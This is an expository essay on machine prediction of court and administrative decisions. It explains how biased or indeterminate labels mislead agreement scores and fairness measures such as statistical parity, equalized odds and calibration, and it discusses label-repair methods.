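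American courts keep electronic files of what each side submits, so a model can try to predict how a case will end before it does. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), Lera, Firouzi and colleagues collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases. At each filing, their model estimated the chance that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only documents already in the file. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

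The model was right 61% of the time, while always answering "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time. These figures are shares of correct answers, so they are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores for employment claims. For about one filing in twenty, the model gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, and 95–97% of those predictions were correct.

A case can be easy to predict for reasons that have little to do with the law, so a confident and accurate forecast does not show that the law was clear. American state courts spend much of their time on routine claims by companies against people without lawyers. If the defendant never responds, the company normally wins by default, and a forecast that it will win is accurate whether or not the defendant owed the money. Lera and colleagues use their forecasts to separate easy cases from hard ones, though they warn that a case may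 look hard only because the file lacks something the parties know.

Politics can make cases predictable too. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of filings, oral arguments and decisions from the US Supreme Court to learn each justice's tendencies. For the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 82% of case results and 74% of individual votes. The corresponding figures from a leading contest for human forecasters were 76% and 80%. The model's accuracy was highest, at about 90%, for cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings. Stiglitz suggests that these cases divide the justices in ways, ideological and otherwise, that are easy for the model to predict. If so, the model agrees with the Court most often in the cases where lawyers argue most about whether the Court was right.

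More information hardly improves predictions for the least predictable filings. Lera and colleagues compared their full model with a simpler one that had only basic facts, such as the area of law and the kinds of parties. In the most predictable group of filings, the two models seldom disagreed, and when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time. In the least predictable group, they disagreed 45% of the time and were right about equally often. The law may not have settled those disputes, or the file may have lacked the decisive evidence. The data can't separate these explanations, although only the first would mean that there was no single right answer.

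### Whose past should a model match?

A court's record combines the rulings of many judges. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) tested whether it matters which judge's rulings a model learns from, using 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. Some models learned from a single judge's rulings, while another learned from the pooled rulings of many judges. The single-judge models reached F1 scores of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the pooled model, even though the pooled model had 20 to 100 times as many training examples. The patterns learned from one judge did not carry over to other judges.

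Zambrano takes this as support for legal realism, the view that results depend on the judge as well as on the rules. The gap in scores slightly overstates the evidence for this view. The best of several models scored 92.85%, and some judges are easy to predict because they nearly always rule the same way. In the whole dataset, 67% of rulings placed the child with the mother, and a model could predict a judge who always did so without any information about the family. The courts may also have heard cases from different kinds of families, which could help explain why the appeal court in Caen placed children with their fathers in 25.5% of rulings and the one in Paris in 16.3%.

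Random assignment avoids the last problem, much as the court's work schedule did in the New York bail study. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, found that US district courts assigned 112,312 civil lawsuits to judges at random, and that facts about a judge's biography still helped to predict the result. The effect may be modest in ordinary litigation. In the later study of pending cases, information about judges and law firms improved predictions only a little once the model had the case file and the results of similar cases, although those results may already reflect the judges' influence.

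Asylum decisions show much larger differences. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag reported that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another granted it to 88%.

These two rates show how little an agreement score may reveal. Suppose the two judges receive equal numbers of comparable applicants, and each applicant either deserves asylum or does not. One model is given neither the judge's name nor any other useful information, so it maximizes agreement by refusing everyone. It agrees with the strict judge in 95% of cases and with the lenient judge in 12%, or 53.5% overall. A second model is given only the judge's name. It refuses all of the strict judge's applicants and grants asylum to all of the lenient judge's, so it agrees with them in 95% and 88% of cases, or 91.5% overall.

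| Model | Agreement with the judges | Right decisions if 30% deserve asylum | Right decisions if 70% deserve asylum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 53.5% | 70% | 30% |
| Goes by the judge's name | 91.5% | 50% | 50% |

The second model is right exactly half the time, whatever share of applicants deserve asylum. If that share is g, the model is wrong about a share g of the strict judge's applicants and 1 − g of the lenient judge's, which averages to one half. This is no better than tossing a coin for each applicant, but a developer who looked only at the model's agreement score would think it worked very well.

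The judges' own decisions can't have been much better. Their grant rates are 83 points apart, so if the same share of each judge's applicants deserved asylum, their error rates add up to at least 83%, and together they were right in at most 58.5% of cases.

Disagreement between judges doesn't always prove a mistake. France's Civil Code allows a court to place a child with either parent or with both in turn, and doesn't rank these options. Two judges who choose differently for similar families may both be acting lawfully, like the sentencing courts in Marmor's robbery example. An asylum claim is different because the judge must determine whether the person qualifies for protection, and the answer shouldn't depend on which judge is assigned the case.

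In either setting, someone who wants a model to decide cases must choose whose past decisions it should match. A model of each judge scores higher because it preserves the differences between judges. It may even enlarge them. A model that predicts from the judge's name would deny even the 5% of claims that the strict judge used to grant. With a pooled model, the result no longer depends on which judge hears the case, but the model also loses the decisions of a judge who departed from the others for a good reason, perhaps after reading the statute more carefully. Comparing scores can't settle this choice, because the model that scores higher still makes a family's result depend on which judge it gets.

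An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges would agree with each other. If two careful judges given the same files would reach the same result in 80% of cases, a model that matches one of them in 95% has probably learned that judge's personal tendencies or used information that reveals the outcome. A score of 78% might be about as good as a careful reading of the files allows. Courts rarely produce this comparison because they don't usually have two judges decide the same case separately.

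### When another court might have ruled differently

At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. The Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges, decides a few of them again, and its judgment is final. If nobody takes a case further, the Chamber's judgment is legally binding, but we don't know what the Grand Chamber would have decided. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) calls such a judgment an indeterminate label if the aim is to predict the Grand Chamber's decision.

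The researchers used 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial. Each model used the facts section of a judgment, which the court had written after ruling, to predict whether the court had found a violation. The researchers trained the models on cases decided before 2015 and tested them on later ones.

Chambers had found a violation in 87.5% of the earlier cases, so always answering "violation" would have produced a high agreement score. To avoid rewarding this, Steging and Zbiegień used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of cases in which the model and the court both answer "violation" and TN the number in which both answer "no violation". FP and FN are the false positives and false negatives. Then

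MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The measure equals 1 for complete agreement, −1 for complete disagreement and about 0 for guessing. By convention, a program that always predicts "violation" also scores 0.

The researchers tried nine ways of handling the uncertain Chamber labels. Seven appear below, each with the label it would give to a case in which five judges found a violation and two did not. Each result is an average over seven models trained on different selections of cases, with the standard deviation across those models in brackets.

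| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Label after a 5–2 vote for a violation | MCC on Grand Chamber rulings | MCC on Chamber rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's decision | Violation | −0.05 (0.06) | 0.14 (0.03) |
| Use the share of votes | 0.71 | 0.02 (0.17) | 0.14 (0.04) |
| "Violation" if any judge found one | Violation | 0.01 (0.19) | 0.12 (0.06) |
| "No violation" if any judge found none | No violation | 0.04 (0.17) | 0.14 (0.03) |
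| Keep only unanimous cases | Left out | 0.01 (0.13) | 0.15 (0.04) |
| Copy the most similar Grand Chamber case | Depends on that case | 0.05 (0.11) | 0.09 (0.07) |
| Train on Grand Chamber cases only | Left out | 0.19 (0.20) | 0.00 (0.03) |

Models trained on the Chambers' own decisions, the usual practice in the field, did slightly better than chance at matching later Chambers and no better than chance at matching the Grand Chamber. Training on Grand Chamber rulings seems to reverse this pattern, but the test included only 34 Grand Chamber rulings. In a sample that small, luck alone typically moves the coefficient used to score the models by about 0.17 in either direction, so even a score of 0.19 could come from a model with no skill. Averaging over seven models doesn't fix this because all seven were tested on the same 34 cases.

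The firmer finding is that the choice of label changes what a model predicts about a particular applicant. For one Chamber case, the average prediction was 0.93 (almost certainly a violation) when a single judge's vote was enough for the label "violation", and 0.02 when the models learned only from unanimous cases. Steging and Zbiegień found no obvious reason in the case for the difference. A developer who never thought about the labels would still have made a choice of label by default.

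The Grand Chamber's judgments are also a debatable standard of correctness. They are final but can be wrong, and the cases that reach the Grand Chamber are not a random sample of the court's work. In an ordinary case that nobody would think of referring to the Grand Chamber, the Chamber's judgment may be excellent evidence of the law.

Settlements create a similar gap, since a case that settles never gets a ruling on who was right. In the employment tribunal data, Watson and colleagues counted settled and withdrawn claims as losses. A worker who settled for £10,000 would have the same label as one whose claim had no merit. Lera and colleagues treat settlement as a separate outcome, but they too count it as a loss for the plaintiff if the court's file records only a dismissal. A model that matches these labels perfectly will predict "loss" for some people with strong claims, because strong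 claims are often worth settling.

### Language models and human judges

The models described so far learned from a court's own decisions. A general-purpose language model can decide a case without that training, so when it disagrees with the judges, we can ask which is wrong.

The best-known comparison builds on an experiment with human judges, reported in Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). In the experiment, 32 US federal judges each had 55 minutes to decide a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Half of them had a sympathetic defendant and half an unsympathetic one, and the experiment separately varied whether the available precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants.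 Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. It responded strongly to the precedent and not at all to sympathy, much like the law students in the same experiment. Rewording the instructions did little to make it behave more like the judges.

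A model that follows the law can score lower on an agreement test than one that copies judges' bias. Suppose, with invented figures and equal numbers of cases, that judges uphold the convictions of 80% of unsympathetic defendants and 35% of sympathetic ones, and that the law supports upholding them all. A program that follows the law upholds every conviction and agrees with the judges in 57.5% of cases. A program that upholds only the convictions of unsympathetic defendants agrees with them in 72.5%. The second program scores 15 points higher because it has learned to favour likeable defendants. The judges' opinions would not reveal this preference, since they never mention it.

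GPT-4o's answers may still have been wrong. Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent as weak, so a judge may have been entitled to give it little weight, and being strongly influenced by it may be a mistake. Posner and Saran leave open whether following the law more strictly made the model a better or worse judge. They point out that few people would consider the students, who decided the same way, qualified to be judges.

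The evidence about human judges is also less settled than the first experiment suggests. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and varied both the law and how sympathetic the parties were. This time they found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. It also made little difference whether the judges applied a firm rule or a standard, a looser test that leaves room for judgment.

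Posner has since compared language models with judges on that case, where the question was which state's law applied. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture he gave in April 2026, reports that the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without a mistake. Under a firm rule, this is good evidence that the models were right and the judges who differed from them were wrong. Under a standard, however, a judge who departs from the most obvious reading may be using discretion the law allows, and counting that as an error assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

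Language models also differ from one another on questions that require judgment. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised on whether to break a contract for a better deal when the other side could receive full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time, a wider gap than the one between the two asylum judges in Miami.

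## Can statistical fairness measures reveal the problem?

Developers who worry that a model is unfair to some group usually compare statistics across groups, such as how often the model grants claims or makes mistakes. Computer scientists have defined dozens of fairness measures for this purpose, and many treat the recorded decision as correct. A model that copies biased officials exactly will satisfy these measures, and a model that corrects the officials' mistakes may score worse.

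### Four common measures

In the formulas below, G is a claimant's group, 1 means a grant and 0 means a refusal. As before, Ŷ is the model's output, Y is the recorded decision and Y* is the right answer. The expression P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) means the share of group A's claims that the model grants.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the model to grant the same share of claims in each group:

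P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Equal opportunity looks only at people whose claims the officials granted, and requires the model to grant the same share of those claims in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equalized odds keeps that requirement and adds a matching one for people whom the officials refused:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

A model that satisfies equalized odds therefore has the same false negative rate and the same false positive rate in both groups.

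Calibration applies to a model that gives each claim a score S, such as a 70% chance of a grant. It requires a score to mean the same thing in each group, so for every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B).

If officials granted 70% of the A claims that scored 70%, they should also have granted 70% of the B claims with that score.

Of these measures, only statistical parity does not use the recorded decision, Y. Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all use Y as the standard.

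The earlier example of two groups shows what difference this makes. Each group has 1,000 claimants, of whom 500 deserve a grant. The officials granted 500 claims in group A but only 400 in group B. The table compares a model that copies those decisions with a model that is right in every case. For calibration, it treats a grant as a score of 100% and a refusal as 0%.

| Measure | What it compares | Copying model (A, B) | Always-right model (A, B) |
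|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all claims the model grants | 50%, 40%: fails | 50%, 50%: passes |
| Equal opportunity | Share of recorded grants the model grants | 100%, 100%: passes | 100%, 100%: passes |
| Equalized odds | The same, plus the share of recorded refusals the model grants | 0%, 0%: passes | 0%, 16.7%: fails |
| Calibration | Share of the model's grants that officials also granted | 100%, 100%: passes | 100%, 80%: fails |

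The always-right model grants 100 claims in B that the officials wrongly refused. The record contains 600 refusals in B, so the model appears to have a false positive rate of 16.7% (100/600) in B and 0% in A. A developer who relied on equalized odds would conclude that the model was too generous to B and might adjust it until it refused those 100 people again.

Equal opportunity cannot distinguish between the two models because it covers only claims that the officials granted, which excludes the 100 they wrongly refused. A model could grant or refuse all 100 without changing its result on this measure.

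The formulas work well if someone can supply the right answers. Measured against Y* instead of Y, the copying model grants 100% of deserving claims in A and 80% in B, so it fails equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. The always-right model then passes all four tests.

A developer usually can't satisfy calibration and equalized odds together, even when the labels are correct. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proved versions of this impossibility result. A model's false positive rate in a group equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t, where p is the share of the group's claims with a recorded grant, v is the model's precision in that group and t is its recall. Suppose a model has 80% precision and 80% recall in both groups. If the recorded grant rates are 50% in A and 40% in B, its false positive rate is 20% in A and 13.3% in B, which violates equalized odds.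 The conflict disappears if the groups have the same recorded grant rate or the model matches the labels perfectly, which is why the copying model can pass both tests. In this example the officials caused the conflict, because the groups would have had equal grant rates if the officials had decided every claim correctly.

### Equal groups or an accurate record?

Statistical parity detects the gap between grant rates of 50% and 40%. But the gap would be the same if only 400 people in B deserved a grant and the officials had decided every case correctly. Anyone who treats the gap as a sign of unfairness is assuming something about the claimants that the files don't show.

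Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, set out the assumptions people make at this point. They separate the qualities that ought to determine a decision from the measurements that stand in for them. A college might want to admit applicants with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only self-reported survey scores. Since nobody can observe grit directly, the college has to assume something about how the scores relate to it.

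One possible assumption is that the record is accurate, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". It says that the distance between any two people in the data is close to their true distance, so people who are alike in the data are also alike in the qualities that matter. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that each group as a whole has essentially the same mix of relevant qualities, though individuals may differ.

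*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) expresses both assumptions in terms of labels. If the record is accurate, Y* = Y. If the groups are equal, Y* is statistically independent of G, so the same share of each group deserves a grant.

These assumptions lead to different programs. The record is the same in every row of the table. The copying model grants 400 claims in B, while an equalizing model grants 500 so that B's grant rate matches A's. The table assumes the best case for the equalizing model, in which it always grants claims from deserving claimants first.

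| People in B who deserve a grant | Assumption that holds | Copying model's mistakes | Equalizing model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | The groups are equal | 100 wrongful refusals | None |
| 450 | Neither | 50 wrongful refusals | 50 wrongful grants |
| 400 | The record is accurate | None | 100 wrongful grants |

Finding out which row is true requires evidence from outside the record, such as new medical examinations of some of the claimants, rather than more files from the same office.

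Friedler and colleagues prove that a program can guarantee similar treatment for truly similar people only if the data represent them accurately. If the data distort one group more than another, two people with the same qualities may look quite different to the program. A program designed to prevent discrimination between groups relies on the assumption that the groups have the same underlying qualities. Friedler and colleagues argue that nearly every proposed method depends on such assumptions, usually without stating them.

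Amazon was developing a tool to select résumés that penalised words revealing an applicant was a woman, such as a mention of a women's chess team. The company had mostly hired men for technical jobs. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) gives two possible reasons. The company may have misjudged how good applicants were, or fewer suitable women may have applied because others had discouraged them from technical careers. Both could be true, and the hiring records alone would not show how much each contributed. Better labels would help with the first problem but not the second, which would remain even if the company judged every applicant correctly.

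Some people accept that groups differ and still want equal selection rates. A college might decide that differences in exam results come from unequal schooling and that it should not hold them against applicants. Equality is then a policy rather than a belief about the data. A college could reasonably consider this policy, but it doesn't fit most adjudication. A larger share of 80-year-olds than 30-year-olds cannot walk 50 metres, so a larger share of them should receive a mobility benefit. Equal grant rates for the two age groups would suggest that the office was misapplying the statute.

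Grant rates can also be equal when many grants go to the wrong people. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 people in each group deserve a grant, and a program decides every A claim correctly but picks 500 people from B by lottery. It satisfies statistical parity, but on average it refuses 250 deserving people in B and gives grants to 250 who don't qualify. The copying model makes only 100 mistakes, yet it fails statistical parity.

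### Preserving or changing past bias

In 2020 the pandemic led England to cancel its A-level exams, which universities use to select students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that adjusted students' grades to match their schools' past results. Strong students could receive lower grades than they deserved because earlier students at their schools had done badly. After a public outcry, students received the grades their teachers had predicted.

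In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the algorithm would look well designed if judged only by how well it reproduced past trends. They check fairness measures for the same weakness by considering a model that matches every label (Ŷ = Y). If such a model is certain to satisfy a measure, they call that measure "bias preserving", because a model can pass it while keeping every bias in the labels. They call the other measures "bias transforming".

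Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration are bias preserving, and statistical parity is bias transforming. Wachter and colleagues applied their test to 20 measures from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias preserving. The 13 include two that qualify only if a model can match the labels without using a protected characteristic, such as race or sex.

There is also a practical objection to these measures. An office can check statistical parity at any time by counting the program's grants in each group, but it needs new labels to check equalized odds. A bank has no labels for the applicants it refuses, and a benefit office stops producing labels once a program replaces the officials who made the decisions.

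Wachter and colleagues favour conditional demographic parity, which compares grant rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. Equalized odds makes the same kind of comparison among people with the same recorded decision. The choice of comparison can completely change the result.

Suppose everyone in A has a doctor's letter, while in B 800 people have doctors' letters and 200 have physiotherapists' letters. Half of the people with each kind of letter cannot walk 50 metres and so deserve a grant. The officials decided every claim with a doctor's letter correctly but refused all 200 claims with physiotherapists' letters. The record therefore shows 500 grants in A and 400 in B, as before.

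| People compared | Copying model grants in A | Copying model grants in B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50% | 40% |
| People with doctors' letters | 50% | 50% |
| People whose claims officials granted | 100% | 100% |
| People who cannot walk 50 metres | 100% | 80% |

A developer who compares people with the same kind of letter will report that letters explain the whole gap. This accurately describes what the officials did, but it doesn't justify the refusals, because the statute has no rule about who must sign the letter. Comparing people by walking ability reveals the problem, but the office can do this only if it knows who can walk 50 metres. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that developers may deliberately choose a comparison that makes their system look good, but reply that the people affected can challenge the choice if developers publish it.

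The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is an example of choosing the wrong characteristic. The tax administration falsely accused many parents of fraud, and its risk-assessment algorithm had used Dutch citizenship as a factor. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* reports the Dutch Data Protection Authority's view that nationality alone could not show whether somebody qualified for the benefit, because lawful residents without Dutch nationality could qualify too. The Authority suggested that the administration could have used a factor combining nationality with registration or a valid residence permit. That factor follows the legal conditions more closely and has less potential to discriminate.

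### The legal argument and its critics

European Union law forbids direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating people less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation may defend such a rule by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means.

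Wachter and colleagues argue that this law aims for substantive equality, which means reducing the effects of past inequality as well as treating everyone alike today. A model that satisfies a bias-preserving measure can reproduce an unjustified gap that people already know about. That gap may be enough to start a claim of indirect discrimination, and the organisation would have to justify the gap. They don't say that bias-preserving measures are illegal, but they recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people in areas with a history of significant inequality, partly because using these measures requires someone to decide openly which differences are acceptable.

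They also make an exception for labels that are certainly correct, such as biopsy results, because preserving what those labels show does no harm. Measures such as equalized odds are useful for finding technical faults too, for example when a model makes more mistakes about one group because it had too few training cases from that group.

A person who sues over a gap may still lose. According to *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, the EU's Court of Justice has no consistent numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage". In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had worked long enough to claim compensation for dismissal. The Court thought this 8.5-point gap did not appear, on its face, to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. The gap between A and B is only slightly larger, at 10 points.

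Even if a court accepted the gap as evidence, the office might defend its model by citing its accuracy on a test set, and some lawyers expect this defence to work. But according to the same article, if biased measurement has affected the labels, accuracy against them is a poor guide to how well the model really works.

The law also limits how far an organisation can go to close a gap. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Court of Justice has been strict about quotas. In *Kalanke*, an employer chose a woman over an equally qualified man because women were underrepresented at that pay level. The Court ruled that employers could not give women automatic priority in this way. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to be hired ahead of a better-qualified man. If a court treated a program that enforces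 equal grant rates as a quota, it would probably find the program unlawful.

Weerts and colleagues argue that courts often shouldn't treat fairness adjustments as quotas, because many of them prevent discrimination instead of giving anyone special treatment. They cite the dating app Breeze, whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute said this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

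This distinction seems sensible, but an office can't use a fairness measure to determine which kind of adjustment it is making. Raising B's grants from 400 to 500 prevents discrimination if the groups are equal, and gives special treatment if the record is accurate.

Philosophers have a more basic objection to calling all such gaps bias. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears when the bank compares people with similar income, assets, education and credit history. Members of the minority do worse on these factors because of discrimination at school, at work and in housing, so they are less likely to repay. Some people would call the algorithm biased because it adds to an unjust inequality, while others would say it predicts repayment accurately.

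The article argues that officials and campaigners who call an algorithm biased are usually demanding that somebody change it. It holds that they may make that demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it, and that people can reasonably disagree about whether justice requires more equal outcomes. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by saying that a reader who sees no problem with existing inequality could reject their argument about preserving it.

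The objection has some force against the claim that the bank must lend to more people in the minority, but much less in the case of the benefit office. The 100 people in B can complain that the office refused them a benefit they are entitled to by statute. They don't need a theory of how wealth or opportunity ought to be distributed.

### Changing a claimant's group

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, takes a different approach. It asks whether the program would have made the same decision about a person if that person had belonged to another group. For a claimant in B with file x, it requires

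P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | x, G = B) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | x, G = B),

where Ŷ(A) is the output she would have received as a member of A and Ŷ(B) is the output she would have received as a member of B.

Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so the developer has to build a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person affects the others. The developer first uses the claimant's file to estimate background facts about her that don't depend on her group, then changes her group in the model and recalculates everything that group membership affects. Finally, the program decides the claim using the recalculated file.

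This is different from changing one entry and leaving the rest of the file alone. Suppose a woman in B can't walk 50 metres. She has a letter from a physiotherapist rather than a doctor, because housing discrimination has pushed her group into districts with few doctors. If the developer changes only the group recorded in her file, the copying model refuses her both times, because the letter counts against her. In the full calculation, if she belonged to A, she would live in a different district and have access to a doctor. The copying model would then grant her claim, so it fails the test.

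That result depends on the causal model. Another developer might treat her district as a background fact that stays the same when her group changes. She would still have a physiotherapist's letter, and the copying model would refuse her both times, so it would pass. The files might fit both causal models equally well, since they show only that people in B more often live in those districts. To choose between the causal models, the developer would need evidence about why they live there.

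A program that applies the statute perfectly can violate counterfactual fairness too. Suppose discrimination at work pushes people in B into heavy manual jobs, which damage their knees. A woman from B who can't walk 50 metres might have been able to walk much further if she had belonged to A. The program pays her now but would have refused her in that case.

More elaborate versions let the developer decide which effects of group membership may influence the result. For the mobility benefit, the result should depend on effects on walking ability but not on effects on the type of letter. This seems the right way to use the method, but the developer has to take that distinction from the statute because the causal model can't supply it.

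Counterfactual fairness does not use the recorded decision as its standard, and Wachter and colleagues classify it as bias transforming. It can reveal bias even in a model that copies officials' decisions perfectly. But it concerns only the effect of group membership, so it can miss decisions that are wrong for other reasons, and a program that refuses everyone satisfies it completely.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

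Many computer scientists describe fairness and accuracy as a trade-off. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) points out that "accuracy" in this research often means agreement with the labels. These labels can be wrong. In the United States, for example, lenders have refused loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. Cooper and Abrams write that for people with wrong labels, "misclassification is in fact the correct thing to do".

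They conclude that when past unfairness has shaped the labels, researchers studying the trade-off between fairness and accuracy are really weighing fairness against unfairness. Some of these researchers acknowledge that the labels are biased but still use them to measure accuracy.

The example of the two groups of claimants shows that the measured loss of accuracy can be misleading. An equalizing model grants 100 more claims in B than the officials did, so it agrees with the record 95% of the time, compared with 100% for the copying model. This five-point drop is the same however many people in B deserve a grant. If 500 deserve one, the share of right decisions rises from 95% under the copying model to 100% under the equalizing model. If 450 do, it stays at 97.5%. If 400 do, it falls from 100% to 95%, which is the only one of the three cases where the measured loss matches the real one.

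Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires three conditions. The fairness measure must not already include accuracy, the label must closely track what matters, and the label must not be biased. Cofone suggests that a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs could meet all three. A biopsy gives a reliable label, and melanoma, a serious skin cancer, is more common among people with lighter skin.

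Statistical parity would do harm in that case. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lighter-skinned patients and 20 of 1,000 darker-skinned patients have melanoma. A perfect program would flag exactly those 120 people. To flag the same number in each group, a program would have to make at least 80 mistakes, by flagging healthy darker-skinned patients, missing lighter-skinned patients who have melanoma, or both.

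Cofone is right that biased labels can make a trade-off appear where none exists, but goes too far in saying that measures such as equalized odds can never reduce accuracy because they are defined in terms of errors. Error rates can be equal without being low. Suppose we know the right answers for 1,000 people in each group, and half of each group deserve a grant. The files for A are detailed, and the best program decides 90% of both deserving and undeserving claims correctly. The files for B are thinner, and the program decides only 80% of each correctly. Overall, it is right in 85% of cases.

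To satisfy equalized odds, the developer would have to make A's error rates match B's. The best program that does this is right in 80% of cases in both groups. It makes 100 more mistakes in A without correcting any in B. This is a real loss of accuracy, even though every label is correct and the fairness measure compares errors. Sandra Mayson, a law professor whom Cofone quotes, has warned that equalizing error rates might reduce accuracy so much that a prediction would no longer be useful.

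Developers may still be able to improve fairness without losing accuracy, because many models can agree with the labels equally often. Two programs might each make 100 mistakes in 2,000 cases, with one making them all in group B and the other making 50 in each group. A developer who stops at the first accurate program may never find the fairer one. Cofone draws on research by Emily Black and others showing that such alternatives are common. Even when fairness and accuracy do trade off at the limit of what is possible, searching for alternatives helps because a developer's first model has seldom reached that limit. But if the labels are biased, a model that looks fairer may not be, because the developer is still counting mistakes against those labels.

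The office could also collect more information about people in B, whose files are thinner. Better medical examinations for them might raise the accuracy of decisions about B to 90% without making any decisions about A worse. Cooper and Abrams object that researchers often recommend collecting more data without considering the burden on people whom governments already watch more closely. The objection is strongest when the extra information is intrusive or could be used against the person who provides it. An examination that helps a disabled claimant prove her case is easier to defend, but if only people in B have to attend one, they face longer waits and more questions for the same benefit.

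## Can the labels be repaired or replaced?

A developer who suspects that officials' decisions were biased can try to correct for the bias before training a model, or collect new labels. A correction relies on an assumption about how the officials went wrong, and the developer can't confirm that assumption from the record. New labels don't repeat the officials' decisions, but they usually still record somebody's opinion.

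### Giving some decisions more weight

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, correct for bias without changing any labels. They assume that every file has a true chance of deserving a yes, and that these chances satisfy some fairness measure, such as equal grant rates across groups. The people who made the recorded decisions tried to be accurate but leaned against one group. The chances of a yes in the record are therefore as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows. (Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.)

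This assumption determines the form of the correction. The odds of a grant are the chance of a grant divided by the chance of a refusal. If the fairness measure is equal grant rates and the developer adjusts one group, the correction multiplies the odds by the same factor, R, for every file in that group. Each recorded grant in the group gets a weight of R/(1 + R) and each recorded refusal gets 1/(1 + R), so a grant counts R times as much as a refusal. The computer finds R in four steps:

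1. It trains a model with R = 1, so that grants and refusals count equally.
2. It compares the model's grant rate for the group with its grant rate for everyone.
3. It raises R if the group's rate is too low and reduces R if the rate is too high.
4. It retrains the model with the new weights and returns to step 2.

In the earlier example of the ambiguous medical report, officials granted 60 of 100 claims in group A but only 48 of 100 in group B, although 60 claims in each group should have been granted. If the developer adjusts group B, the procedure converges to R = 1.625.

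| B claims with the ambiguous report | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 48 | 0.619 | 29.7 | 60% |
| Refused | 52 | 0.381 | 19.8 | 40% |

The model now estimates a 60% chance of a grant in both groups, so it treats B's claims like A's instead of refusing them all. Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumptions, training with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels with some kinds of file counting for more than others.

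But the procedure would produce the same weights if only 48 of the B claimants deserved a grant and the officials had made no mistakes. It equalizes the grant rates because the developer assumed they should be equal.

Jiang and Nachum also tested the method on images of handwritten digits, for which they had the true labels. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then pushed the model towards giving the answer "2" for 10% of images. A model trained in the ordinary way on the altered labels classified 88.2% of the test images correctly. Their method raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved by training on the true labels. However, the 10% target came from the true labels, and a benefit office has no such figure.

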